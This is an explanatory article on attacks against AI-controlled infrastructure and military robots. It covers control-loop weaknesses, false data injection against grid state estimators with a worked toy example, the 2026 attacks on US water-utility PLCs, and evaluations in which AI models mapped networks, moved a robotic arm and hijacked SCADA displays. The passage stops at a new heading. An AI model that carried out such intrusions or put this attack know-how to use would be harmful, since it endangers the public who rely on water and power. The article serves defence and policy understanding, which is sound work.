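# Attacks on AI-controlled systems and the misuse of military robots

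## What can be attacked in a machine that runs itself

An AI-controlled system is any machine or installation that uses software that can perceive or learn to choose actions with a physical effect, such as a power grid that balances its own load or a car that steers itself. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to stop it, mislead it or take command of it. A military robot is an uncrewed air, ground or sea vehicle that armed forces use, whether a person or its own software steers it. It is misused when someone other than its rightful operators gets it to act, perhaps against the troops who own it.

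Neither problem began with AI. Computers have run pumps, breakers and motors for decades, and engineers call these computers and their networks operational technology (OT). Early OT was hard to reach from outside because it ran on isolated networks with its own protocols and specialised hardware. Owners then connected it to their business networks, opened it to remote access and rebuilt it with standard computers and operating systems. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, these changes added new functions but removed much of OT's isolation.

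An attacker who breaks into a waterworks' computers can move water, whereas a break-in at a bank exposes information or money. In 2008 Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that this interaction with the physical world is the main difference between control-system security and ordinary computer security. Their field had worked out how to protect information, but not how an attack affects the algorithms that control a physical process.

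### The control loop in a water plant and a drone

The basic unit of a machine that runs itself is the control loop. As NIST describes it, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller, which calculates a command from the reading and a target value, the set point. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. People monitor and adjust the loop through an operator screen, and engineers access it with remote maintenance tools.

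A plant that supplies a town with drinking water has sensors for well levels, flows, tank levels, pressure, acidity, cloudiness and leftover chlorine, according to the list for water utilities in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* by Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues. Its actuators are pumps and the equipment that adds chemicals. A programmable logic controller (PLC) connects the two. It is a small industrial computer that reads sensors, opens valves and starts motors.

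Learned models mostly work outside this loop. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, describes them mainly as tools for spotting faults, predicting maintenance or advising operators. But some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models themselves, for tasks such as balancing load or holding a safe state.

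A patrol drone runs the same loop much faster. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an estimator combines the sensor readings into an estimate of the drone's position and attitude. A controller compares that estimate with a set point, such as the next position on the route, and computes a correction. A mixer turns the correction into commands for each motor. Most drivers for the inertial sensors, which measure the drone's acceleration and rotation, take a thousand samples a second. A radio connects the drone to a ground station.

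An attacker can interfere with this loop at every step, beginning with the sensors. In the plant, cutting the level signal from a tank leaves the PLC without a reading, and altering it can make a full tank look half empty, so that the pumps keep running. The drone's vulnerable sensors are those that rely on outside signals. Its satellite receiver picks up faint radio signals, which an attacker can drown in noise (jamming) or replace with false ones that the receiver accepts as real (spoofing). An attacker can also place an adversarial example in view of its camera, which is an object or image altered so that a learned model misreads it. The inertial sensors need no outside signal and are harder to attack from a distance.

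The next step is the estimate, which a single false reading can distort, and the error then carries into every later step. But the system can also compare readings at this step. If the satellite position jumps while the inertial sensors register steady flight, one of them is wrong. The Berkeley group proposed a similar check for plants. Engineers know how a tank should respond to its pumps, so a level that fails to respond is evidence of a fault or an attack.

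Even when every sensor reading is accurate, an attacker can change the control loop's goal by altering the set point, the alarm threshold or the drone's route. An attacker can also skip the earlier steps and send a forged command directly to the valve or motor. PX4's mixer enforces certain limits on what the motors do, which guards against an absurd command but not against a reasonable command to fly to the wrong place. Plants have separate safety systems as a last line of defence, and NIST lists interference with them among the incidents that could endanger human life.

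Attackers can also target the command link, which is the radio, cable, satellite or internet connection between a machine and its operator. If the link fails, the operator loses sight of the machine, control over it, or both. If an attacker falsifies the data it carries, a compromised machine can appear normal to the operator. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered on computers in Iran in 2010, intercepted traffic to and from PLCs so that operators could not see what it had changed. If the link lacks authentication, which verifies the identity of a user or the source of a command, the machine cannot distinguish an outsider's commands from the operator's.

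Whoever controls an update to a device's firmware, its built-in software, can change how the device reads its sensors, what it decides and what it shows the operator. Owners also have reason to update slowly, because an upgrade can take months to plan and some security patches breach a control system's certification. Legitimate updates can do harm too. In March 2008 a monitoring computer at a nuclear power plant rebooted after an update and wiped data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water and shut the plant down. An attacker who could produce the same gap in the data would have caused the same shutdown.

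### Disrupt, deceive, seize

An attacker on this loop aims to disrupt the machine so that it stops or loses its information, deceive it so that it acts on something false, or seize it so that it follows someone else's commands.

Cárdenas and colleagues modeled denial of service and deception mathematically in their 2008 paper. They describe the process by its physical state, the commands it receives and the measurements it sends back, and they model an attack as a term added to the commands or measurements. If the added term exactly cancels the signal, nothing arrives, and the attack is a denial of service. Any other added term is a deception. A correct measurement labeled with the wrong time or sender will also mislead a controller.

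They then define security by its physical outcome. The owner sets a safe range, such as a minimum and maximum water level in a tank. The adversary can block *p* channels for a length of time *q*. The system is secure if, whichever channels the adversary picks, some sequence of commands still keeps the process within the range with high enough probability. It follows, as the same group noted in later work, that the damage from lost signals depends on how fast the process changes. A large tank may stay within its range for an hour without signals, while a hovering drone whose controller lost its inertial data would have much less time.

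A forged command deserves its own name because it lets the attacker choose what the machine does, although control theorists usually count it as a form of deception. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) covers both attackers who send the actuators malicious commands to take over the process and attackers who replay old sensor readings from normal operation. A monitor that checks only the sensor readings cannot detect the replay. Deception and control overlap in practice, since an attacker who feeds a drone a false position may steer it without touching its command link.

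### Who attacks

NIST lists hostile governments, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees and malicious intruders as sources of threat, alongside accidents and natural disasters. States have the most to spend. Stuxnet used four previously unknown software flaws and stolen certificates, and its makers knew the exact configuration of the target system, which led many analysts to suspect a government. Criminals seek payment. In 2008 a senior CIA analyst described intrusions into European power utilities followed by extortion demands. A lone intruder can do harm with very little equipment. In the same year a Polish teenager used a modified television remote control to switch tram tracks, derailing four trams and injuring twelve people. Terrorist attacks are the hardest to document, and the Berkeley group's 2008 list of deliberate attacks on control systems attributes none to a terrorist organisation.

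Insiders already have knowledge that other attackers must steal. In January 2000 the new sewage control system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. Pumps failed to run, alarms did not sound, and the control centre lost contact with pumping stations. About a million litres of sewage flooded a hotel's grounds, a park and a river. The operators first blamed leaking pipes, and did not suspect an attack even when they saw valves opening without a command. It took them months of logging to find that fake controllers were operating the valves. The attacker, who made 46 reported attacks, had worked for the contractor that installed the system and hoped that the water company would hire him to fix it.

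### Levels of autonomy

A machine's autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre defines autonomy simply as handing a machine a task that a person used to do.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets out three levels of human control over weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) summarises. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Some guided missiles that need no further steering after launch are in this class. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can act by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported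 that this last class was not yet in widespread development and that US policy did not prohibit it.

Civil plants have a similar scale of automation. NIST advises owners to build systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode, in which operators do more, and then to manual operation.

More autonomy makes a machine harder to jam but easier to deceive. A drone that needs no command link keeps flying when an enemy jams it, which is much of its appeal to armed forces. But a remote pilot who sees a river on the video feed while the map shows a runway knows that something is wrong. With no person in the loop, only other software can catch a false input, and only if its designers foresaw that kind of falsehood. An article in Defense One (2015) makes this its main argument for keeping people involved. It argues that testers can harden a system only against risks they know about,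 so some failures will always get through, and that people should serve as circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge.

It is less clear how much protection a human operator provides. Maroochy's operators were in charge throughout and took months to recognise an attack. Stuxnet's victims saw nothing wrong on their screens. An operator who sees the machine only through a channel the attacker controls can detect an attack little better than the software can. CISA therefore recommends training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. It also warns that staff who rely on automation forget how to run the plant by hand, and that trouble can escalate before anyone notices when a model controls equipment directly.

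### Two early forecasts

A two-day workshop at University College London in February 2019 put the two threats on one list. Its subject was crime that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The 31 participants came from universities (14), government, police and defence bodies (10) and companies (7), and six small teams rated 18 possible crimes on four criteria:

- harm to victims or society
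- criminal profit, which included terror or reputational damage where that was the aim
- achievability, or how feasible the crime would be
- defeatability, on which a high score meant that the crime was hard to stop

Each team sorted the crimes for each criterion on a grid with few places at the extremes and many in the middle. The organisers turned the positions into scores from −3 to +3, averaged them across teams and standardised them. They then combined the four:

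severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum stands for the chance of success and the second for the damage. Because the formula takes the lower of the two, a crime ranks high only if it is likely to succeed and would do serious damage.

Disruption of AI-controlled systems ranked among the six crimes of highest concern. The participants imagined widespread power failures, gridlocked traffic and a breakdown of food supply. They rated harm and profit high and defence difficult, since a complex control system is hard to protect completely. They rated achievability lower, because such an attack usually requires detailed knowledge of the target or access to it.

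Military robots ranked in the middle group. The teams considered only the risk that criminals or terrorists would get hold of them. They thought this could be very harmful and very profitable, so, given the formula, doubts about feasibility or confidence in countermeasures seem to have held the ranking down. They also admitted that they were guessing, since armed forces keep their capabilities secret.

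Faked audio and video ranked first, according to University College London's press release *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). The ranking reflects the fears of one mostly British group in early 2019 rather than data on attacks, and the organisers were unsure how to weigh the four criteria against each other.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published a year before the workshop, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues forecast that AI would lower the cost and skill required for attacks over about the next five years. If they were right, the workshop's main reassurance about disruption, that few people know enough to cause it, weakens with time.

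The most distinctive risk Brundage and colleagues describe for robots is that a single attack could make many of them fail together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. This could happen where one AI system on a central server runs many robots, or where many robots run identical software and receive the same input. In their worst case, an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons causes large-scale friendly fire or strikes on civilians. Such an attack could give the attacker control of a whole fleet, whereas seizing a remotely piloted vehicle gives control of only that vehicle. Brundage and colleagues inferred this possibility from the design and cited no incident. They also cautioned that their wider set of scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and that some might prove technically impossible within the report's five-year horizon.

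## Breaking into the networks behind power and water

Participants in the London workshop thought that disrupting an AI-controlled system would usually take detailed knowledge of the target or access to it. In July 2026 attackers easily got access to water-plant controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, and changed the passwords. Utilities in at least seven US states reported incidents, some of which degraded their operations, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

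The devices were ordinary PLCs that follow a fixed program. But a learned model that runs a plant has to act through the same kind of device, so an attacker who controls the PLC does not need to fool the model.

### From the office network to the pump

A utility's computers form layers. The top layer is the office network, where staff read email and send out bills. In the bottom layer, PLCs are wired to pumps, valves and breakers. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software runs between the two. It collects readings from many PLCs, displays them on the operators' screens and sends the operators' commands back to the PLCs. Engineers write the PLCs' programs on separate workstations, often in ladder logic, a notation that looks like an electrical wiring diagram.

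A careful owner uses network segmentation, putting firewalls between these layers and a buffer zone between the office and the plant so that no office computer can connect directly to a PLC. An intruder who gets in through an employee's email then has several more barriers to cross. The most valuable machine along the way is the SCADA server, because the PLCs already accept its commands.

Some PLCs are in places with no office nearby, such as pumping stations. A simple way to let technicians check one remotely is to wire a cellular modem straight to it. If the modem accepts connections from anyone, an outsider can reach the PLC without passing through any of the layers above. Many of the July attackers got in this way. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026) quotes a CISA statement that the targeted systems commonly had a PLC connected directly to a cellular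 modem.

### Why a controller obeys strangers

Industrial devices exchange readings and commands in set formats called protocols, and many of the protocols in use include no authentication. A programmable logic controller (PLC) that uses such a protocol will stop a pump for anyone who can send it the command. Because this weakness is part of the protocol's design, an ordinary security patch does not fix it.

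CISA addressed this problem in February 2026 in *Barriers to Secure OT Communications*. The agency warned that an attacker on such a network can impersonate a device or alter a message on its way to one, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Secure versions of the protocols have existed for more than two decades. CISA asked operators in water, energy, transport and other sectors what keeps them from using these versions, and its guidance covers cost, complexity, delays on slow links, encryption that hides traffic from inspection, and incompatible equipment.

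Operators also fear downtime, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Some owners therefore keep the old protocol and "wrap" its traffic with a gateway that authenticates messages between parts of the network. Anything the gateway doesn't cover remains unprotected.

Many PLCs can also require a password, but only if the owner sets one. CISA's *Secure by Demand*, a January 2025 guide for buyers of industrial equipment, lists insecure default settings and passwords, weak authentication, limited logging and known software flaws among the common weaknesses of OT products.

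Official warnings are a poor guide to which of these weaknesses attackers use. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports on a study of 236 suppliers of water equipment by Securin, a cybersecurity firm. Advantech had the most critical flaws, but none of them appeared in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Only two advisories concerned Unitronics, but attackers broke into at least 75 of its controllers through default or missing passwords from November 2023 to January 2024. Securin has a commercial interest in showing that official lists fall short, but the attacks of July 2026 followed the same pattern as those on Unitronics.

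Published flaws matter, and Securin found 20 that attackers had exploited but that were missing from CISA's catalogue. Attackers seldom need a rare, undisclosed flaw of the kind that Stuxnet's makers collected.

Utilities often do not know that a device is online, because a contractor installed the modem without recording it. CISA advised even utilities with mature security to check for modems installed by operators, vendors or system integrators, since routine scans may miss them. The security firm Forescout found that seven in ten exposed controllers of one Rockwell Automation model connected through mobile networks, according to TechRadar.

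Contractors also tend to give different customers similar network set-ups. The FBI and EPA noticed this among several victims whose set-ups came from third parties, and warned that attackers who break into one customer's network may be able to get into others the same way. This is a small-scale version of the common-mode failure that Brundage and colleagues feared in fleets of robots.

### The attacks of 2026

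The United States and Israel began a military operation against Iran early in 2026. On 7 April, EPA (2026) announced a joint warning with the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) that Iranian-affiliated attackers were exploiting, and in some cases disrupting, equipment at US drinking water and wastewater systems.

A more alarming CISA advisory, dated 22 July, reported that attackers had changed or deleted the control logic on PLCs, manipulated the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm functions, according to the law-firm briefing *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (Mondaq, 2026). Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a process could become unsafe without anyone knowing, because the displays looked normal and no alarm went off. Stuxnet had hidden its effects from operators in much the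 same way.

A cruder and much wider wave of attacks followed a few days later. On 26 and 27 July, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota in a coordinated operation and locked operators out. One treatment plant went offline for a few hours. On 1 August, Michigan reported attacks on nine of its systems, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, and in November Securin reported similar incidents in at least 12 states.

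In nearly every case, the attackers connected to an exposed Rockwell controller, set their own password and changed its network address, so the utility could no longer monitor or control it. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites. The FBI and EPA explained that the effects depended on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into pipes through leaks, so some towns told residents to boil their water.

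In July, the attackers seized the controllers but in most cases used them only to cause disruption. Nothing in the public record shows that they tried to poison a town's water. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. Minnesota's utilities kept delivering water to residents, and an official in Michigan said all nine systems there were operating safely. The hundred targets were also a small share of the country's roughly 151,000 water plants.

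It is harder to say who was responsible. Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's alert of 30 July named a country. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* noted that officials cited in media reports suspected Iranian hackers, but that the FBI and Minnesota had not confirmed a culprit. By 13 August two groups with Iranian links, APT IRAN and the CyberAv3ngers, had claimed the Minnesota attack, though such groups benefit from claiming attacks even if they did not carry them out.

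In testimony reported on 18 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin blamed Iranian state-sponsored groups and pro-Iranian criminals for attacks on US infrastructure since the start of the conflict. He added that Iranian attacks had historically been localised and done minimal damage, according to *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

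The British case had a more serious effect, but there is less evidence about it. The Telegraph reported on 22 August that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown at about the time the US water attacks began. It said the country's wider power supply was not affected. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind both campaigns. He said the type of plant and the devices the hackers had reached were still unknown. A later Help Net Security article, *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, described it as a gas-turbine plant.

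Attackers were meanwhile preparing to target other equipment. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), published in August, reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers, disguising the scripts as monitoring tools, and getting into exposed devices that still had the default login or had only minimal protection. The targeted models include safety controllers, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous.

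The attackers read data from the controllers and in some cases wrote to them. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably scouting, refining their techniques and preparing for later disruption. The advisory reports no outage from this campaign and names no country.

In the most recent case on record, staff at the Algonquin Dam, which regulates the Fox River in Illinois, blocked a break-in attempt in November and kept the dam operating safely. According to Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River*, state officials had no indication of a link to other incidents. They did not disclose whether the intruder was targeting the dam's controls or its office computers.

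### What AI changes for the attacker

The Siemens campaign is direct evidence that attackers now use AI against industrial controllers. The five agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write a working attack script. Brundage and colleagues had forecast this fall in cost and skill in 2018. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once might have had to obtain a specialised device, or study its technical manuals, before they could target it.

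None of this shows that AI caused an outage. The FBI had seen the July lockouts only on Rockwell controllers, and resetting a password on an open device does not require AI. When Help Net Security reviewed the water attacks and the British shutdown in the autumn, nobody had publicly attributed any of them to AI. The November reports on Iranian attacks and on the Illinois dam did not attribute those incidents to AI either.

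Dragos reported in May 2026 that an attacker who broke into several government organisations in Mexico had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's model Claude, to map their networks. The AI identified a management interface at a water utility as a route towards the control systems, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. The AI wrote no new kind of exploit, but it helped the attacker pick a target and work out a way in faster and with less expert knowledge.

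The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no security product to sell, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and measures how far AI models get through an attack on them. One range requires 32 steps through a corporate network, and the other, Cooling Tower, requires seven steps against an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance kept rising with the computing budget, with no plateau.

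AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave the models their first foothold, and the networks were small and undefended. AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

### The Booz Allen test

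Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm and government contractor, built a test site closer to a real plant and published preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. Its isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, simulated a factory with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real PLCs, SCADA software, a motor drive and a robotic arm, divided into separate network zones. The firm used two advanced models that it declined to name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade report. It gave the models the networks' boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents, source code or advanced guidance on industrial equipment. The models needed human approval before exploiting a flaw or moving anything.

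The models reached all eight objectives. In one run, they went from breaching the outer perimeter to reaching the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this time. In another run, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and limits of movement, and moved it within minutes.

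In the test of the SCADA software, a model first altered the wrong version of the operators' interface and saw no change on the screens. It then checked which version the control room was using, rebuilt its change and took over the full display. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. From that gateway, it could have commanded the controllers and falsified the operators' screens at the same time, the combination that CISA had described in real attacks in July.

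The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could. But in a single run they did work that once took a team of specialists days, from mapping the network to repairing a failed exploit.

The models eventually reached all eight objectives, but that count is weaker evidence of reliability than AISI's count of attempts. A person also approved each dangerous step, so the test does not show how the models would have performed without supervision.

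### Plans on paper

Frenos, another security company, tested only planning. It gave ten models information about potential targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps to a set objective. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

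Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Three others that Frenos counted as frontier systems did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the strongest foreign one succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the strongest US one in 5.2%.

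The models' plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the models did not have, and Frenos stressed that it had not shown the models choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. But the company's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple harness, the software that guides a model through a task, and that a better one might have raised the scores. According to ExecutiveBiz, Booz Allen, which separately tested 18 US and Chinese models for its Cyber Weapon Index, similarly argued that a weaker model can do real harm once an attacker pairs it with attack tools and memory.

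Booz Allen, Frenos and Dragos all sell security, so they benefit from alarming results. AISI's results also give some support to the general trend, but they don't confirm specific figures such as 90%.

By contrast, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems in several realistic simulated networks, found that they often missed hidden points of entry, performed inconsistently between runs and failed in the long chains of steps that follow a first break-in. They also set off honeypots, decoy machines that exist only to reveal intruders. The networks were general rather than industrial, and newer models have appeared since the study was published in June. The study still suggests that AI attackers can be easy to detect, which could help defenders.

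### What slowed the models

Ordinary defences in the Booz Allen laboratory slowed the models, flagged unusual behaviour or blocked some actions. These defences included firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools, which watch individual computers for suspicious activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local-control setting kept a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often switched methods or found another route, so the defences mainly delayed them.

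Time helps defenders only if someone notices the intruder. The advisory on Siemens controllers lists warning signs for owners, including commands that change a controller outside maintenance hours, connections from computers that engineers do not use, and changes without a work order. A plant's network traffic is usually regular, so an intruder's commands stand out more than they would in an office. But a 16-minute intrusion still leaves staff very little time to read an alert and act on it.

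As the SCADA gateway showed, segmenting a network does little good if one machine has legitimate connections to every part of it, and a supervisory server needs many such connections to do its job. The five agencies recommend one-way gateways where plants send out operating records, so that data can leave the control network but nothing can come back in. These gateways cannot protect a channel through which operators must send commands.

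The local-control setting worked differently, by blocking remote commands. The FBI and EPA recommend something similar for PLCs. Many have a key switch that, in its "run" position, prevents changes to the device's program, configuration and firmware. The agencies advise engineers to turn it to another position only while they load new software. They also warn staff to check the program before locking it, because the switch would also protect a malicious program from changes.

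They also urge utilities to practise running their plants by hand, which limited the damage in July for those that could do it.

Defenders can also use AI to work faster. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had Claude re-create attacks on a model water-treatment plant to study its defences. According to Anthropic, they estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks.

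Most of the July victims, however, needed a simpler fix: taking the controller off the public internet or putting it behind a gateway that checks who is connecting. Even that takes staff and time. Thomas argued in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* that finding every exposed device, rebuilding remote access and checking each controller can take days or weeks, while the Minnesota attacks suggested that defenders may have only hours. During the Biden administration, the EPA tried to require basic security measures at water utilities, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. On 17 November, more than three months after CISA told utilities to disconnect their controllers, Securin still found 791 Rockwell controllers of a single model online.

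## Feeding false data to the controllers of grids, plants and traffic

The July 2026 intruders took over the water utilities' controllers. An attacker can instead falsify the readings a controller uses, causing it to do the wrong thing while following its program exactly. The harm depends partly on whether the software acts on those readings itself or advises a person, who may doubt the advice.

### Where software decides and where it advises

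Learned models in power and water plants still mostly advise operators. Language models are usually used in the business offices, furthest from the machinery, on data exported from the plant. But CISA and its partner agencies report that equipment makers increasingly build models into devices, for instance to predict changes in a grid's frequency. The agencies expect future devices to use AI to modify the control process too.

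In 2018 Google gave a learned system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres, after a first version that only recommended settings to staff. Many cities have traffic lights that adapt to traffic, usually through hand-written rules or conventional optimisation. Google's Green Light project sends city engineers suggested timings that they can accept or refuse. Signal controllers that learn their own policy are still mostly a research subject.

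Driverless taxis are the clearest case of learned software that acts without asking first. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 2,500 cars at the start of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). By late in the year it had more than 4,000 in 15 US cities, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. A Waymo car that is unsure how to proceed contacts a remote worker. The worker cannot take the wheel, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but suggests the safest action, which the car's software normally carries out.

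### How false readings pass a grid's checks

Operators cannot measure everything on a power grid, so software estimates its condition from the meters they have. The unknowns, called state variables, are quantities such as the voltage at each bus, a junction where lines, generators or customers connect. In the simplified linear model that engineers often use,

z = Hx + e

x is the list of state variables, z the list of meter readings and e the meters' errors. H is a table of numbers that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. A grid has more meters than state variables, so the software looks for the estimate x̂ that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more precise meters.

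The extra meters also let the software check for bad readings. It calculates what the meters should have read if x̂ were correct and subtracts this from the actual readings to get the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual's overall size exceeds a threshold, the software reports that some readings are bad. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will tolerate.

This catches a broken meter, because a broken meter disagrees with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that it fails against an attacker who knows H and can alter the right readings. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by some error c. Adding Hc to the readings makes the new best fit x̂ + c, and the new residual is

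(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before the attack, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large c is. Apart from the usual meter errors, the false readings are exactly what the meters would have shown if the grid had been in the false state. Researchers call this a false data injection attack.

For example, a toy grid might have one unknown, x, and two perfect meters. The first meter reads x and the second reads 2x, so a true value of 10 gives readings of 10 and 20. If both meters have equal weight, the best estimate of x is the first reading plus twice the second, divided by five.

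| Readings | What the attacker did | Estimate | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | nothing | 10 | 0 |
| (13, 26) | added 3 and 6 | 13 | 0 |
| (13, 20) | added 3 to the first meter only | 10.6 | about 2.7 |

In the last row, an estimate of 10.6 implies readings of 10.6 and 21.2. The actual readings differ from these by 2.4 and 1.2, so the residual is √(2.4² + 1.2²), or about 2.7. The alarm goes off if the threshold is below that. The clumsy attack also has less effect, moving the estimate by only 0.6.

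Protecting either meter makes an undetectable attack impossible. To shift the estimate by c undetected, the attacker has to add c to the first meter and 2c to the second. Nothing can be added to a protected meter, so c must be zero. On a real grid, the operator has to protect a set of meters that can determine every state variable on their own. This takes at least as many meters as there are state variables, but the others can stay unprotected.

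In simulations on a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that altering 10 meters was usually enough to plant a chosen error in the estimate of one chosen state variable. The attacker has to know the grid's configuration, which is generally hard to obtain, and has to change the readings before the estimator uses them. The researchers' proof covers only the linear model, which is simpler and less accurate than the full equations of an alternating-current grid. Control rooms use the estimate to work out what would happen if a line or generator failed, and then adjust the grid accordingly, so an undetected error can lead to a wrong physical action.

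Because the attack depends on knowing H, one defence is to keep changing H by varying the electrical properties of some lines. This is called moving-target defence. *ROAM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the changes, and tests two learned defenders on simulated grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses. The defenders did worse against an attacker that had also learned to adapt. In the most exposed cases, one measure of their performance worsened by a factor of 2.6 on the 14-bus grid and 1.9 on the 57-bus grid.

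### What a learned controller adds

A learned controller has weaknesses that a grid's estimator does not. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for each result and adjusts itself to score higher. The resulting controller selects actions from readings without following rules that anyone wrote. A modest change in the readings can make it switch to a very different action, and an attacker who has the model, or a good copy, can compute which change will have this effect. Altered images exploit the same weakness in software that interprets what cameras record.

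An AI controller is also not guaranteed to behave sensibly in conditions unlike its training data. Such conditions can arise without an attacker, as a plant's equipment and processes change and the model becomes less accurate. CISA and its partners call this loss of accuracy "drift".

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, measured how false readings affect a learned controller on a local distribution network, where the operator has to keep the voltage at every bus within 5% of its nominal value. They simulated a standard 123-bus test case with 20 solar installations added. Once an hour, the controller read the voltages and set the solar inverters, capacitor banks, voltage regulators and batteries. The simulated attacker had full access to the model and could shift each reading by up to 10% of the nominal value.

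Over 50 simulated days, the controller breached the voltage limits 650 times without any attack, or about once every two hours. The count rose to 3,000 when the attacker computed false readings in a single step, and to 5,437 when the attacker refined them over 20 steps.

Chung and Zhang then trained new controllers on both true and false readings, a method known as adversarial training. A controller trained against the stronger attack had no breaches under either attack. One trained only against the weaker attack had none under that attack but 257 under the stronger one. The training therefore protects less well against attacks stronger than those the designers anticipated. The best controller was also tested only on false readings no larger than those in its training. However, a shift of 10% is twice the deviation that the limits allow, so a separate plausibility check might have caught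 some of the false readings.

In a simulation in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), altered readings led a learned controller to take unsafe actions with a generator and an energy store, which overloaded a power line. The attacker could query the controller but could not see its internal workings.

A learned controller can also fail when its readings are accurate but the grid itself has changed. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked past winners of Learning to Run a Power Network, a contest in which software keeps a simulated grid running by switching lines and adjusting generators. Their attacker had learned which lines to disconnect to do the most damage, and it reduced the winning agents' performance by more than 90%.

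Even random line cuts reduced one winning agent's average time before a blackout on a 118-bus grid from 738 time steps to 55. Further training against the attacker improved the agent's results both with and without attacks.

### Phantom cars at a Cologne junction

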